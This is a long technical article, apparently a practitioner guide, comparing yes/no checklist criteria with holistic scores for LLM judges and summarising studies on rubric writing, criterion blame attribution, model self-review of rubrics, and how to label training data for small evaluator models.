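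The holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main prompt for splitting the answer didn't, which might have affected the results. Zhang therefore used 50 ASQA candidates to test a version of the splitting prompt that asked for completeness. Opus stayed at 78%, compared with 88–94% for three versions of the holistic prompt, so reminding the judge about omissions did not make up for the lack of a list of what to look for.

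Writing criteria in advance from a policy or model answer is like splitting the reference, because both produce a list of what an answer should contain. Zhang's results therefore count against judging an answer only by its own claims, not against yes/no criteria in general.

The results also depend on whether an omission should count as a failure. When Zhang personally labelled 60 of the candidates, nine ASQA half-answers became "supported" because everything in them was correct. Under those labels, splitting the answer got one or two more right than the holistic prompt, and splitting the reference came last for every judge. One person's labels for 60 candidates can't settle which method is more accurate, but they show that a change of standard can reverse the ranking. On 100 answers written by models, splitting the reference accepted only 16–38% of the full versions. That figure is hard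 to interpret because some of those answers may have been incomplete, but a shop that wants short replies could also see good ones rejected if its reference contains more than the customer needs.

### Adding a checklist to an overall judgement

A judge can also work through a checklist and then give its own overall verdict, so nobody has to add up the answers. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, using GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. GPT-4o also wrote the checklists, using six methods that varied their length and detail or had the model revise its first attempt.

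In the pairwise task, judges chose the better answer in each of 885 pairs from the LLMBar benchmark. In the direct scoring task, they graded 250 answers from InFoBench, a test of instruction-following, from 1 to 5. The researchers ran every judgement ten times and compared three policies: no checklist, a checklist every time, and a checklist only where the runs without one were inconsistent.

In the pairwise task, checklists usually helped. Six of the eight judges did worst without one, and selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. In direct scoring, selective use made no significant difference in any combination. No method of writing checklists was consistently best.

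Checklists raised the pairwise accuracy of small judges only slightly, although these judges might seem to have the most to gain from guidance. In direct scoring, more frequent use of checklists helped some judges, including the 8-billion-parameter Ministral, and made little difference to others. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that judges may already apply much of what the checklists contain.

The researchers then looked for unhelpful items by taking checklists that had moved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's scores away from human scores and removing one item at a time. Removal brought the score closer to the human score for 42.0% of these items on LLMBar and 40.7% on InFoBench. These percentages cover only checklists that made the scores worse, not all checklists. The effects were also small. If removing an item only changed the score at random, about half of the removals would look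 like improvements, so many of these items may have been harmless.

The researchers also read a sample of the criteria and considered over 85% usable, and 77% of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written. The human grades were an uncertain target, since the correlation between InFoBench's expert raters was only 0.353 on easy instructions and 0.519 on hard ones. A sensible criterion can lower alignment with the grades because the people who gave them paid little attention to it.

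Splitting an essay grade into traits has had similarly mixed results. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between model and human grades. On one argumentative essay question, GPT-4o with examples and context in its prompt reached 0.44 for the overall grade and 0.47 to 0.55 for separate traits such as organisation and word choice. Llama 3.1 70B did better on the overall grade (0.58) than on the traits (0.49 to 0.55). The human grades came from two datasets with somewhat different standards, so small differences are hard to interpret. Across their tests, more complex rubrics tended to lower agreement with people, but simpler prompts didn't reliably raise it.

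### Separate questions in SESSE and Prosa

*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) derived its questions from a judge's own mistakes, whereas the checklists so far came from people or from a model that read the task. The judge first chose the better answer overall in each of 1,985 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferences. It then used the pairs it got wrong to write questions of the form "If a certain condition applies, which answer does better on a certain quality, A or B?" Software sorted these into 25 groups and kept up to ten varied questions from each. For a new pair, the judge picks the relevant groups and answers each question with A, B or "not applicable", and the majority decides.

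On 1,000 new pairs, this was slightly to moderately less accurate than asking the same judge for one reasoned overall choice.

| Judge | Overall choice | SESSE | Pairs that SESSE left tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

The accuracy figures exclude ties, which favours SESSE because the overall judge still chose correctly on about two-thirds of them. If a coin toss settled each tie, SESSE would trail by 1.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 6.3 points with each of the other two judges. Splitting up the decision therefore didn't help the weakest judge. Giving it questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't raise its best accuracy either.

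SESSE's advantage is that staff can look up which questions decided a case. Its specific questions raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5% on requests that a model should refuse. On harmless requests that look dangerous, accuracy fell by 27% in relative terms because the system applied safety questions where they didn't belong. The full set of questions took about 282 calls per pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with only two questions per group, which greatly reduces the number of calls, but a single overall choice takes just one.

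The strongest result for separate yes/no questions comes from a benchmark that ranks whole systems. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese and had three judge models from different companies score the replies of 16 models. In the holistic version, the judge read a checklist for context and gave one score from 1 to 10. In the yes/no version, it gave a verdict on each of about 13 criteria per conversation. The researchers then removed 34.9% of the criteria, including those that every model passed or every model failed and those whose verdicts changed between identical runs.

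| | Holistic | Yes/no, all criteria | Yes/no, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the same rank under both judges, for the pair of judges that differed most | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average gap between neighbouring models, out of 100 | 2.24 | 2.22 | 3.26 |

Most of the gain in agreement came before the filtering, so separate verdicts seem to have made the ranking depend less on the judge. The filtered result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose which criteria to drop using the same 16 models and three judges they used to measure agreement. One filter also removed criteria that the two best models failed and the worst model passed, which favours the existing ranking. A fairer test would apply the remaining criteria to new models and judges.

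The gaps widened mostly because filtering left fewer criteria to divide by. Dropping a criterion that every model passes doesn't change the difference in how many criteria two models pass, but that difference is then divided by a smaller total. If all the dropped criteria had been of this kind, the average gap would have grown by 54%, but it grew by 47%. Splitting the score without filtering did not widen the gaps.

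Prosa also has no comparison with human ratings. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing three reference answers, including its own, and then came first in the ranking. It may deserve first place, and two of the three judges also ranked it first under holistic scoring. But if the criteria favoured GPT-5.2's style, all three judges would have applied the same preference and still agreed perfectly.

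### Checklists and overall ratings in clinical examinations

Medical educators have compared the two formats for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates perform a task at each of a series of stations while an examiner marks them. The examiner may fill in a checklist of actions, a global rating scale with a few broad graded items, or both.

Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents at eight stations with simulated operations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist and then a global rating, while another gave only a global rating. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 45 studies with 1,819 trainees. In all the figures below, 1 means perfectly consistent scores.

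| | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Regehr: consistency across stations | 0.79 | 0.89 after a checklist, 0.85 alone |
| Ilgen: agreement between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Ilgen: consistency between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Ilgen: consistency across stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Raters agreed about equally well with either format. Global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next, perhaps partly because examiners used the same scale at every station but a different checklist for each task. The consistency of global ratings between items may also be overstated, since an examiner with a good general impression may give high marks for everything. The estimate of checklists' consistency between items comes from only four studies and is very uncertain.

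The older argument for global ratings is that they reflect expertise, whereas a checklist gives the same mark for a step whether the surgeon performs it fluently or clumsily. In Regehr's study, checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the global rating raised this to 71%. Filling in a checklist beforehand did not significantly improve the global rating.

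Later evidence is more mixed. Ilgen and colleagues found that the two formats usually separated trainees of different levels about equally well. When one did better, it was usually the global rating. The same examiner completed both forms in 39 of the 45 studies, so one score could have influenced the other. Wood and Pugh trace the belief that checklists miss expertise mainly to one study with two psychiatry stations. In their own data on internal medicine residents, scores rose equally with training under both formats at 13 of 27 stations. Only one station showed a rise in ratings but not in checklist scores.

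The choice of items also affects how well a checklist works. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) used the same examination results from 155 medical students to compare lists of about 20 actions with shorter lists of the actions that help to tell one diagnosis from another. The shorter lists had higher internal consistency (0.92 against 0.80) and separated strong from weak students better. Routine actions that students perform without thinking had mostly added noise to the longer lists.

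The surgeons in Regehr's study were experts, so their overall ratings drew on knowledge that wasn't on any form. A language model may lack that kind of knowledge in a specialised field. A checklist can supply some of it, which may be why CheckEval helped judges that graded badly, but SESSE shows that a weak judge can also misapply detailed questions. A team can check whether a checklist helps its own evaluator by scoring a few hundred human-labelled outputs with a checklist and with a single overall score, then comparing both sets of scores with the human labels.

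### Which format to use

Collecting both kinds of score is most useful while a rubric is new. If an output passes every criterion but gets a low overall score, the rubric may have a gap, or the overall score may reflect something irrelevant, such as length. Someone has to read the output to find out which. The team should get the two scores in separate calls, because a judge that has just completed a checklist may base its overall score on its checklist answers.

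| Property of the task | Format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A policy or reference lists what a good answer must contain | Yes/no criteria, written from that source | Splitting the reference was the most accurate method on ASQA in Zhang's study |
| Staff need to see and correct individual faults | Yes/no criteria | Each verdict can point to a specific fault |
| The team compares systems and may change judges | Yes/no criteria, checked against human ratings | Rankings in *Prosa* depended less on the judge |
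| The only decision is which of two answers is better, and the judge is already accurate | Overall judgement | SESSE needed many more calls and was no more accurate |
| Quality depends on fluency or on how the parts work together, and the judge knows the field | Overall judgement | Expert ratings added information to checklists in Regehr's study |
| Tasks vary too much for anyone to write and test criteria for each | Overall judgement | One global scale can cover many tasks, as Ilgen and colleagues note |
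| The rubric is new, or an unexpected omission would be costly | Both | Disagreement between the scores can expose a missing criterion |
| Outputs are long and uneven | Both, with criteria for each part | The criteria locate weak parts, and the overall score covers how well the parts fit together |

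## Writing the yes/no criteria

The shop can work out from its policy what a correct reply should contain, but not how the assistant goes wrong, so it should start by reading real replies and writing a sentence about what is wrong with each bad one. Pairs of good and bad replies to the same question are especially useful, because any difference between them is a candidate criterion. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a model proposes two to six criteria that a preferred answer meets better than a rejected one. The model also writes plausible but worse versions of good answers, which a team can use if it has few near misses of its own.

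Each failure then becomes one condition that the evaluator can check with the information it has. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) had its expert writers split any criterion that joined conditions with "and", and warned against facts that a judge can't verify from the rubric. "States the correct deadline" works only if the evaluator sees the policy. Otherwise the criterion has to be "States that the limit is 30 days from delivery". Some conditions are better checked with ordinary code. In *RubricEval* (2026), all four judges had trouble with criteria about format, and GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about order or sequence.

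"Yes" should always mean a better output. If replies shouldn't promise a refund date, the criterion "Promises a refund date" adds a point for a mistake. The writer also has to decide what happens when a criterion doesn't apply, such as one about postage when the customer asked only about the deadline. The writer can add "answer yes if the customer did not ask about postage" to the criterion. That is harmless when every criterion must pass, but it inflates a score based on the share of "yes" answers. A reply that meets three of six relevant criteria scores 0.50, and counting four irrelevant ones as "yes" raises this to 0.70. For such scores, it is better to record "not applicable" separately and leave those criteria out of the total.

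Overlapping criteria count the same mistake twice. If the shop added "Does not promise a refund date" to its six criteria, the score for the reply about the lamp would fall from 0.83 to 0.71, even though the reply contains no new mistake. A simple test for overlap is to remove one criterion and see whether anything goes unchecked. Generated rubrics often have this problem. *CDRRM* (2026) randomly removed one to three generated criteria from each training example, retrained a reward model, and concluded that many of the criteria were redundant.

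The criteria should also vary in difficulty, since a criterion that every output meets can't help rank the outputs. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) start with eight sample answers and have a model split any criterion that more than two of them meet. This raised the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20. In a live monitor, a criterion that nearly every output meets can still be useful. For example, the shop may want to know when the assistant contradicts itself, even if it almost never does.

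The team should then test the draft on outputs that people have already labelled good or bad. They look for good outputs that received a "no" and bad ones that received only "yes" answers, and revise the criteria responsible.

### Two bad criteria and their replacements

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine faults that rubrics can have, based on expert critiques of 85 real ones. Two of them are compound criteria and vague wording. Suppose the shop's first draft had one broad criterion, "Is accurate and complete", instead of the three about the deadline, unsupported claims and unanswered questions. Suppose it also had "Uses plain language", which is still in the rubric.

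| First draft | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Is accurate and complete | Several conditions in one | "States that the limit is 30 days from delivery"; "Claims nothing beyond the policy"; "Answers every part of the question" |
| Uses plain language | No shared standard | "Contains no unexplained legal or trade term, such as 'RMA' or 'restocking liability'" |

With the compound criterion, the reply that promises the money within three days meets three of the four criteria and scores 0.75. A much worse reply that also gives the wrong deadline and doesn't answer the question about postage scores 0.75 too. With separate criteria, the first reply scores 0.83 and the second scores 0.50.

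The vague criterion makes scores depend on the evaluator. Two evaluators that agree on every other criterion could give the same reply 0.83 and 0.67, a difference as large as the penalty for a wrong deadline. If every criterion must pass, an evaluator that marks one clear reply in ten as too complicated will reject 10% of otherwise good replies. The replacement is easier to apply but narrower, since a reply without jargon can still be hard to follow. If that happens in real replies, the shop needs another criterion to catch it.

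### How criteria determine strictness

Asgari, Ying and colleagues show in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that when an evaluator rejects too many good outputs, the criteria can matter far more than the model. They invented 12 cloud-computing setups, each with two security problems that a report had to mention, such as a publicly readable folder of payroll files, and minor points that it could leave out. They wrote 24 correct reports and 48 with one planted flaw each: a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem placed on the wrong system or an exaggerated impact.

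One of the researchers wrote six criteria for each setup, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve. A report passed only if it met every criterion. The researchers gave the judge the same criteria as a checklist, as a paragraph for a single overall verdict, and as separate items to score from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

| Correct reports that passed | Checklist | Paragraph | Scores from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
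| Hand-written criteria | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Model-generated criteria | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

The hand-written and generated checklists both caught every flawed report in all three forms, so they differed only in how many correct reports they rejected. The judge in the table is Claude Sonnet 5.5. With Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as judges, the hand-written checklist passed 96–100% of correct reports and the generated one passed 0–4%.

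The generated criteria required things that a correct report didn't need, such as a recommendation to disable public access. This doesn't show that people write better criteria than models do, because the person who wrote the criteria by hand had also planned the flaws and knew what a correct report could leave out, while the model saw only a description of each setup. When the researchers later added a real problem to each setup that the original criteria didn't cover, the hand-written rubric caught none of the 12 reports that didn't mention it. All three judges were Claude models, so judges from different companies might agree less.

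In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a classifier given only the text of a rubric, and not the output, predicted judges' verdicts better than chance. This is consistent with content being important, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with planted flaws, because some criteria are harder to meet and will get more "no" verdicts from any judge.

The choice of judge model did matter when the rubric was a generic 1–5 scale for groundedness, completeness and actionability. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

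### The cost of each added criterion

If an output must meet every criterion, each criterion's false rejections add up. Ten criteria that each wrongly reject 5% of good outputs, independently of one another, will together pass only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good outputs, even though no single criterion has a high error rate. Adding criteria doesn't lower the pass rate for good outputs if those outputs always meet the new criteria. Going from two to four to six hand-written criteria raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52.1% to 74.0% and then 100%, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%.

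The rule for combining the verdicts also had a large effect. Another rubric, which Opus wrote with 4 to 10 criteria per setup, passed 5.6% of the correct reports in an enlarged set of 108. Allowing one "no" raised this to 69.4%, whereas three rounds of rewording by the model left it at 5.6%. The looser rule also passes any flawed report that fails only one criterion, so it isn't a substitute for removing unnecessary criteria.

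Overall accuracy can hide the problem when most of the test reports are flawed. If nine out of ten were flawed, that generated rubric would be 89% accurate, because it caught 98.6% of flawed reports. The hand-written rubric would be 85% accurate on the same test set, even though it passed 97.2% of correct reports and caught 83.3% of flawed ones. Teams should report the share of good outputs passed and the share of bad outputs caught separately.

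Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries that are consistent or inconsistent with a conversation. RAGTruth contains answers and summaries that people checked for claims unsupported by the source. Opus wrote ten general criteria for each dataset in order of importance, and Sonnet judged the outputs with the first three, six or all ten.

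| Method | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 criteria | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 criteria | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 criteria | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the checklists barely helped. On SummEdits, the overall verdict had the highest average of the two rates. On RAGTruth, three criteria beat the overall verdict by less than a point, and ten criteria did much worse.

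RAGTruth was also the exception to the finding that presentation hardly matters. When the ten criteria were presented as a paragraph, 75.0% of faithful responses passed, compared with 41.2% when they were presented as a checklist. One criterion ruled out conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports, and about half of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed it. Answering a question from several passages often requires a small inference, which the human annotators had accepted. A judge that reads the criteria as a paragraph can overlook one borderline inference in a good answer, but with a checklist the same inference makes the answer fail.

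### Finding the criteria that cause false fails

To judge which criteria are useful, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each rejected output equally among the criteria it failed, so if it failed three, each gets one-third. A criterion's share counts as credit if the output was bad and as blame if it was good. Counting how often outputs fail each criterion isn't enough, because a bad output may fail several at once.

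The equal division comes from the Shapley value, a method in game theory for sharing a result among the players who produced it. If we add the criteria to an empty rubric in random order, the first failed criterion changes the verdict from pass to fail, and each failed criterion is equally likely to come first.

Suppose the shop adds "Thanks the customer" to its rubric and tests it on three replies.

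| Reply | Human label | Failed criteria | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises the money within three days | Bad | Claims nothing beyond the policy | 1 credit |
| Leaves out the deadline and next step, and doesn't thank the customer | Bad | States the correct deadline; Gives the next step; Thanks the customer | ⅓ credit |
| Is correct but doesn't thank the customer | Good | Thanks the customer | 1 blame |

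"Thanks the customer" gets one-third of a unit of credit and a full unit of blame. If the shop deletes it, the good reply passes and both bad replies still fail. The shop needs to keep "Claims nothing beyond the policy" because no other criterion catches the first bad reply.

The deadline criterion is harder to assess from these figures. The shop could delete it alone without changing a verdict, but if it deleted all three criteria that the second reply failed, that reply would pass. The shop therefore needs to recalculate the shares after every deletion. A criterion may also have no credit only because the sample contains no example of the failure it is meant to catch, and a team should keep it if that failure would be serious.

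In the set of 108 reports, the hand-written criteria had 60 units of credit and one of blame. The rubric that passed 5.6% of correct reports had 34 units of blame, one for each correct report it rejected. Some faulty criteria can be found without labels. A criterion that almost every output fails probably requires something that the task doesn't.

### When a model reviews its own rubric

Asking a model to check a rubric for gaps and ambiguities takes little effort, but the model can't identify which requirements matter to the team without labelled examples. Asgari and colleagues showed 36 labelled reports and the judge's answers to Opus. One revision raised the share of correct reports that the generated rubric passed from 5.6% to 81–83%, and the rubric still caught every incorrect report it had caught before. One of the new criteria required the report to mention any other real weakness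 in the setup.

Having the model write its own test reports did not help. The judge agreed with the intended verdicts on at least 71 of 72 tests in every round, but the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The model had included security recommendations in its examples of good reports, so the tests could not show that the recommendations were unnecessary.

The researchers then had models review both the hand-written rubric and the one improved with labels for four rounds, without access to further labels.

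| Starting rubric and measure | Start | Opus, two runs | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: correct reports passed | 97.2% | 5.6% and 11.1% | 63.9% | 5.6% |
| Improved with labels: unanticipated omissions caught | 100% | 25.0% and 8.3% | 25.0% | 66.7% |

The models added requirements for security recommendations to the first rubric. In the second rubric, Opus deleted the criterion about other weaknesses as too vague, while Sonnet replaced it with a fixed list that didn't include the new problem. There were only 12 unanticipated omissions, so the exact percentages in the second row are uncertain, but all three models made the rubric worse.

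Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other criterion caught, and only two had contributed to any false fails. Replacement criteria caught many of the same reports. For instance, revised versions of the rubric improved with labels still caught every planted flaw and stopped catching only the unanticipated omissions.

The human-labelled datasets gave similar results. For rubrics already improved with labels, one round of review by Opus reduced the share of good outputs that passed from 78.4% to 54.9% on SummEdits and from 71.4% to 46.4% on RAGTruth. A model may report faults too readily. When Aich and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in a rubric or answer "none", it answered "none" for only 18% of the unaltered expert rubrics, though some of these may have had real faults.

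Restricting the model to deleting or merging criteria avoided the damage on the security reports, but on SummEdits it still reduced the share of good summaries passed from 78.4% to 70.6%. Asgari and colleagues also tested automatic rules for accepting changes. The rules protect criteria that came from people or labels, prevent the deletion of any criterion that catches errors no other criterion catches, and reject additions that fail good outputs. With these rules, nine of ten series on the security reports stayed within five points of their starting quality. In the tenth, the software wrongly treated a rewritten criterion as new, and the share of correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. The final rubric therefore still needs testing on fresh labels.

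### Revising criteria from disagreements

Disagreements between models and people can show which criteria need work. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 21 yes/no questions about how well medical and social research papers reported their statistics. Average agreement with an expert ranged from about 10% on one question to nearly 100% on others.

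The language models often accepted partial reporting. For example, one question was whether a paper gave the number of cases per class for every statistical model it tested. When a paper gave the numbers for only some of the statistical models, the language models tended to answer yes, while the experts answered no. The researchers split this question into one about the final model and another about all the models tested. They also added examples for vague terms and removed conditions, so that "If classification of cases in a trajectory is the goal, is entropy reported?" became "Is entropy reported?"

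On the original 38 papers about post-traumatic stress, Fleiss' kappa among the five models and the expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60. Kappa was 0.60 and 0.61 on papers from two new fields, but the researchers didn't test the old checklist on those. They also dropped four difficult questions, which would raise agreement even if the wording of the rest had stayed the same. Some of the human answers for the new version came from mapping the old answers onto the revised questions.

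Better agreement on each question didn't always produce a better ranking. For GPT-5 mini, kappa with the expert rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the rank correlation between its total scores and the expert's fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The other four models' rankings improved. After a revision, a team that uses total scores should check them as well as the individual verdicts.

### Human and generated criteria

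People can't write a new rubric for every prompt in a large system, so many teams have a model generate them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared model-generated rubrics with human-written ones on 1,147 pairs of answers. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined them. Judges then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they generated themselves, or with the human-written one.

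| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Generated rubrics helped, but human-written ones helped much more. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because the researchers selected difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. All of these judges are older than the strongest current models.

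The generated rubrics often missed what mattered in the request. One user asked for code that would convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the answer to state that this was unrealistic, while the generated one required particular programming tools. With the generated rubric, the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case. Generated rubrics included 26–54% of the human criteria, with the highest share coming from CheckEval's method, which starts from questions written by people. Generating more rubrics for each prompt didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% with 4 to 32 generated rubrics, whereas two randomly chosen human criteria were enough for 75.4%.

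Generated rubrics can also make a judge less accurate than it is without one. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers in 55.6% of pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions. Its accuracy fell to 42.9% with a rubric written from the prompt alone. It rose to 66.8% when the model saw sample answers before writing the rubric, and to 73.3% with the full method of splitting, filtering and weighting the criteria. A rubric based on sample answers did not help Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 57.4% without a rubric, 56.0% with the sample-based one and 64.8% with the full method.

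In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) separated good generated rubrics from bad ones. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges and chose 300 pairs of answers for which GPT-5 rated at least one of the underlying model's rubrics good and at least one bad.

| Accuracy | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

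GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the correct answer from the wrong one, so a team that doesn't know the correct answers couldn't select the good rubrics as reliably. The table still shows how much a rubric can help or mislead a small judge.

C2 trains a model to write helpful rubrics and a judge to recognise misleading ones and decide without them. For each pair with a known answer, the model writes 16 rubrics, and software measures whether each one moves the judge towards or away from that answer. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. With the weaker Tulu 3 judge, C2 averaged 58.3% across four benchmarks, but an ordinary judge reached 70.4% with rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model. A team with a weak judge may therefore gain more from a better rubric writer.

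### One fixed rubric or a new one for each prompt

A fixed rubric suits a narrow task such as refund questions. The shop can test each criterion on hundreds of replies, compare scores from one month to the next and collect many training examples for every criterion. But general criteria can miss what a particular request needs or, as on RAGTruth, forbid something the request requires.

A rubric for each prompt can include those details, but each criterion will be tested on few outputs. The choice of rubric writer also affects the scores. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rubrics from one model are consistent with one another but differ considerably from those of other models. A team that generates rubrics should therefore save each one and use it for every answer to that prompt, so that all the answers are judged by the same requirements. The team can also filter rubrics using known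 preferences. *OpenRubrics* (2025), for example, keeps only rubrics that favor whichever of two answers a human preferred. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) provides open-source software for comparing ten published methods of generating checklists.

For tasks that fall between these cases, a team can keep the criteria fixed and change only the facts it gives the evaluator. If the shop starts selling furniture with a 14-day return limit, the team can keep "States the return limit for this product" in the rubric and supply the correct limit each time. It can still use its earlier test results for that criterion, and it doesn't have to generate a new rubric for each question.

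## Labelling training examples with verdicts and written reasons

Once the criteria work on test replies, the shop can collect examples to train a small evaluator. Each training record holds one verdict on one criterion, with everything the evaluator needs to reach it. For the reply about the lamp, one record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's question, the delivery date and the full return policy |
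| Output | The assistant's whole reply |
| Criterion | Claims nothing beyond the policy |
| Reason | The reply promises the money within three days. The policy gives no refund time. |
| Verdict | No |

Because the input includes the policy text, the record stays correct even if the shop later changes its policy. A reply judged on six criteria produces six records. The shop should also note the version of the rubric and who or what gave each verdict, so that it can find the affected records if a criterion changes or a labeller proves unreliable.

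### Human and teacher labels

Verdicts can come from people or from a teacher model. People cost more, but a small evaluator trained on a teacher's verdicts also learns the teacher's mistakes. Some of those mistakes are random. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent three language-model judges the same requests twice, the judges changed 7–14% of their verdicts. Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces this noise, but not the mistakes that the teacher makes every time.

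A second model is a weak check on the teacher's labels, since models share many of their mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the cases where Jev, one of the classifiers they tested, was most confidently wrong on graded criteria. The three language-model judges gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on those cases. People therefore need to check at least a sample of the teacher's labels.

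A team can also have people give the verdicts and a teacher write the reasons. The teacher can judge each example without seeing the human verdict, and the team then keeps only the reasons that led to the same verdict. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) uses this filter. It removes every example the teacher gets wrong, and the small evaluator may need those most. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) instead shows the teacher the label and asks for a reason. This keeps every example, but the teacher may write a convincing reason for a label that is wrong.

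### One criterion per request or the whole rubric

Judging each criterion in a separate request is meant to avoid the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences the ratings of others. For example, an evaluator that has just caught the invented refund time might judge the reply's language more harshly. Separate requests keep one verdict from influencing the next, but the evaluator still reads the whole reply and may form a general impression of it.

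Language models show signs of the halo effect, but it is unclear whether they are worse than people. Sunkavalli measured how strongly essay scores for different traits remained correlated after statistical adjustment. The correlation averaged 0.26 for the model judges, about the same as for the more halo-prone group of human raters. In a second analysis, which calibrated people and models together, no model judge exceeded the more halo-prone human rater on either of two essay sets. The human figures rose from 0.00–0.26 in the first analysis to 0.36–0.59 in the second, so Sunkavalli warns against comparing halo figures across studies.

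Using a separate request for each criterion has not generally made verdicts more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three language-model judges both ways on nine sets of outputs, and only four of the 27 differences in accuracy were statistically significant. Reading the whole rubric at once raised two judges' accuracy by about 6 points on learners' essays, while separate requests raised one judge's by 5.3 points on long answers and another's by 4.5 points on assistant replies. With the essays excluded, no judge was clearly more accurate overall with either method. There were about five times as many separate requests, but they cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much in total, because the judge writes a verdict and explanation for each criterion either way.

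Switching methods changed more individual verdicts than repeating the same whole-rubric request did, by 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points. A team should therefore avoid mixing the two methods in its training labels.

Answering one question can also improve a judge's answer to the next. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had judges rate explanations of why a request had been denied, then used AUROC to measure how well the ratings predicted whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. GPT-6 Luna's rating of general quality reached 0.94 when it came straight after a question about whether the advice would work, but 0.89 when given in a separate request. The better rating partly repeated the previous answer, so a score that added the two would count some of the same judgement twice.

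Separate requests let the shop change one criterion without relabelling the other five. Whichever method it uses, the instructions should explain how to judge criteria with several parts. The prompts in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tell the judge to answer yes only if every part is met.

### Reason before or after the verdict

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the verdict comes first, it is already fixed when the model starts writing the reason, so the reason can only justify it. *SCOTT* (2023) makes this argument for training small models to write their reasoning first. That order allows the reason to affect the verdict but doesn't guarantee that it will.

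Reasons that come after the verdict can still be useful in training. *Boosting LLM Translation Skills without General Ability Loss via Rationale Distillation* (2024) cites a study by Wadhwa and colleagues in which small models learned more when the teacher's reasons came after the labels. An evaluator trained this way can also stop after giving its verdict, which saves time and money. But those experiments did not involve evaluators, so a team would need to test both orders on its own task. The reason should come first if the evaluator is meant to reason before deciding, and the verdict should come first if the reasons are only extra training material.

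### AdvancedIF: training on human verdicts and justifications

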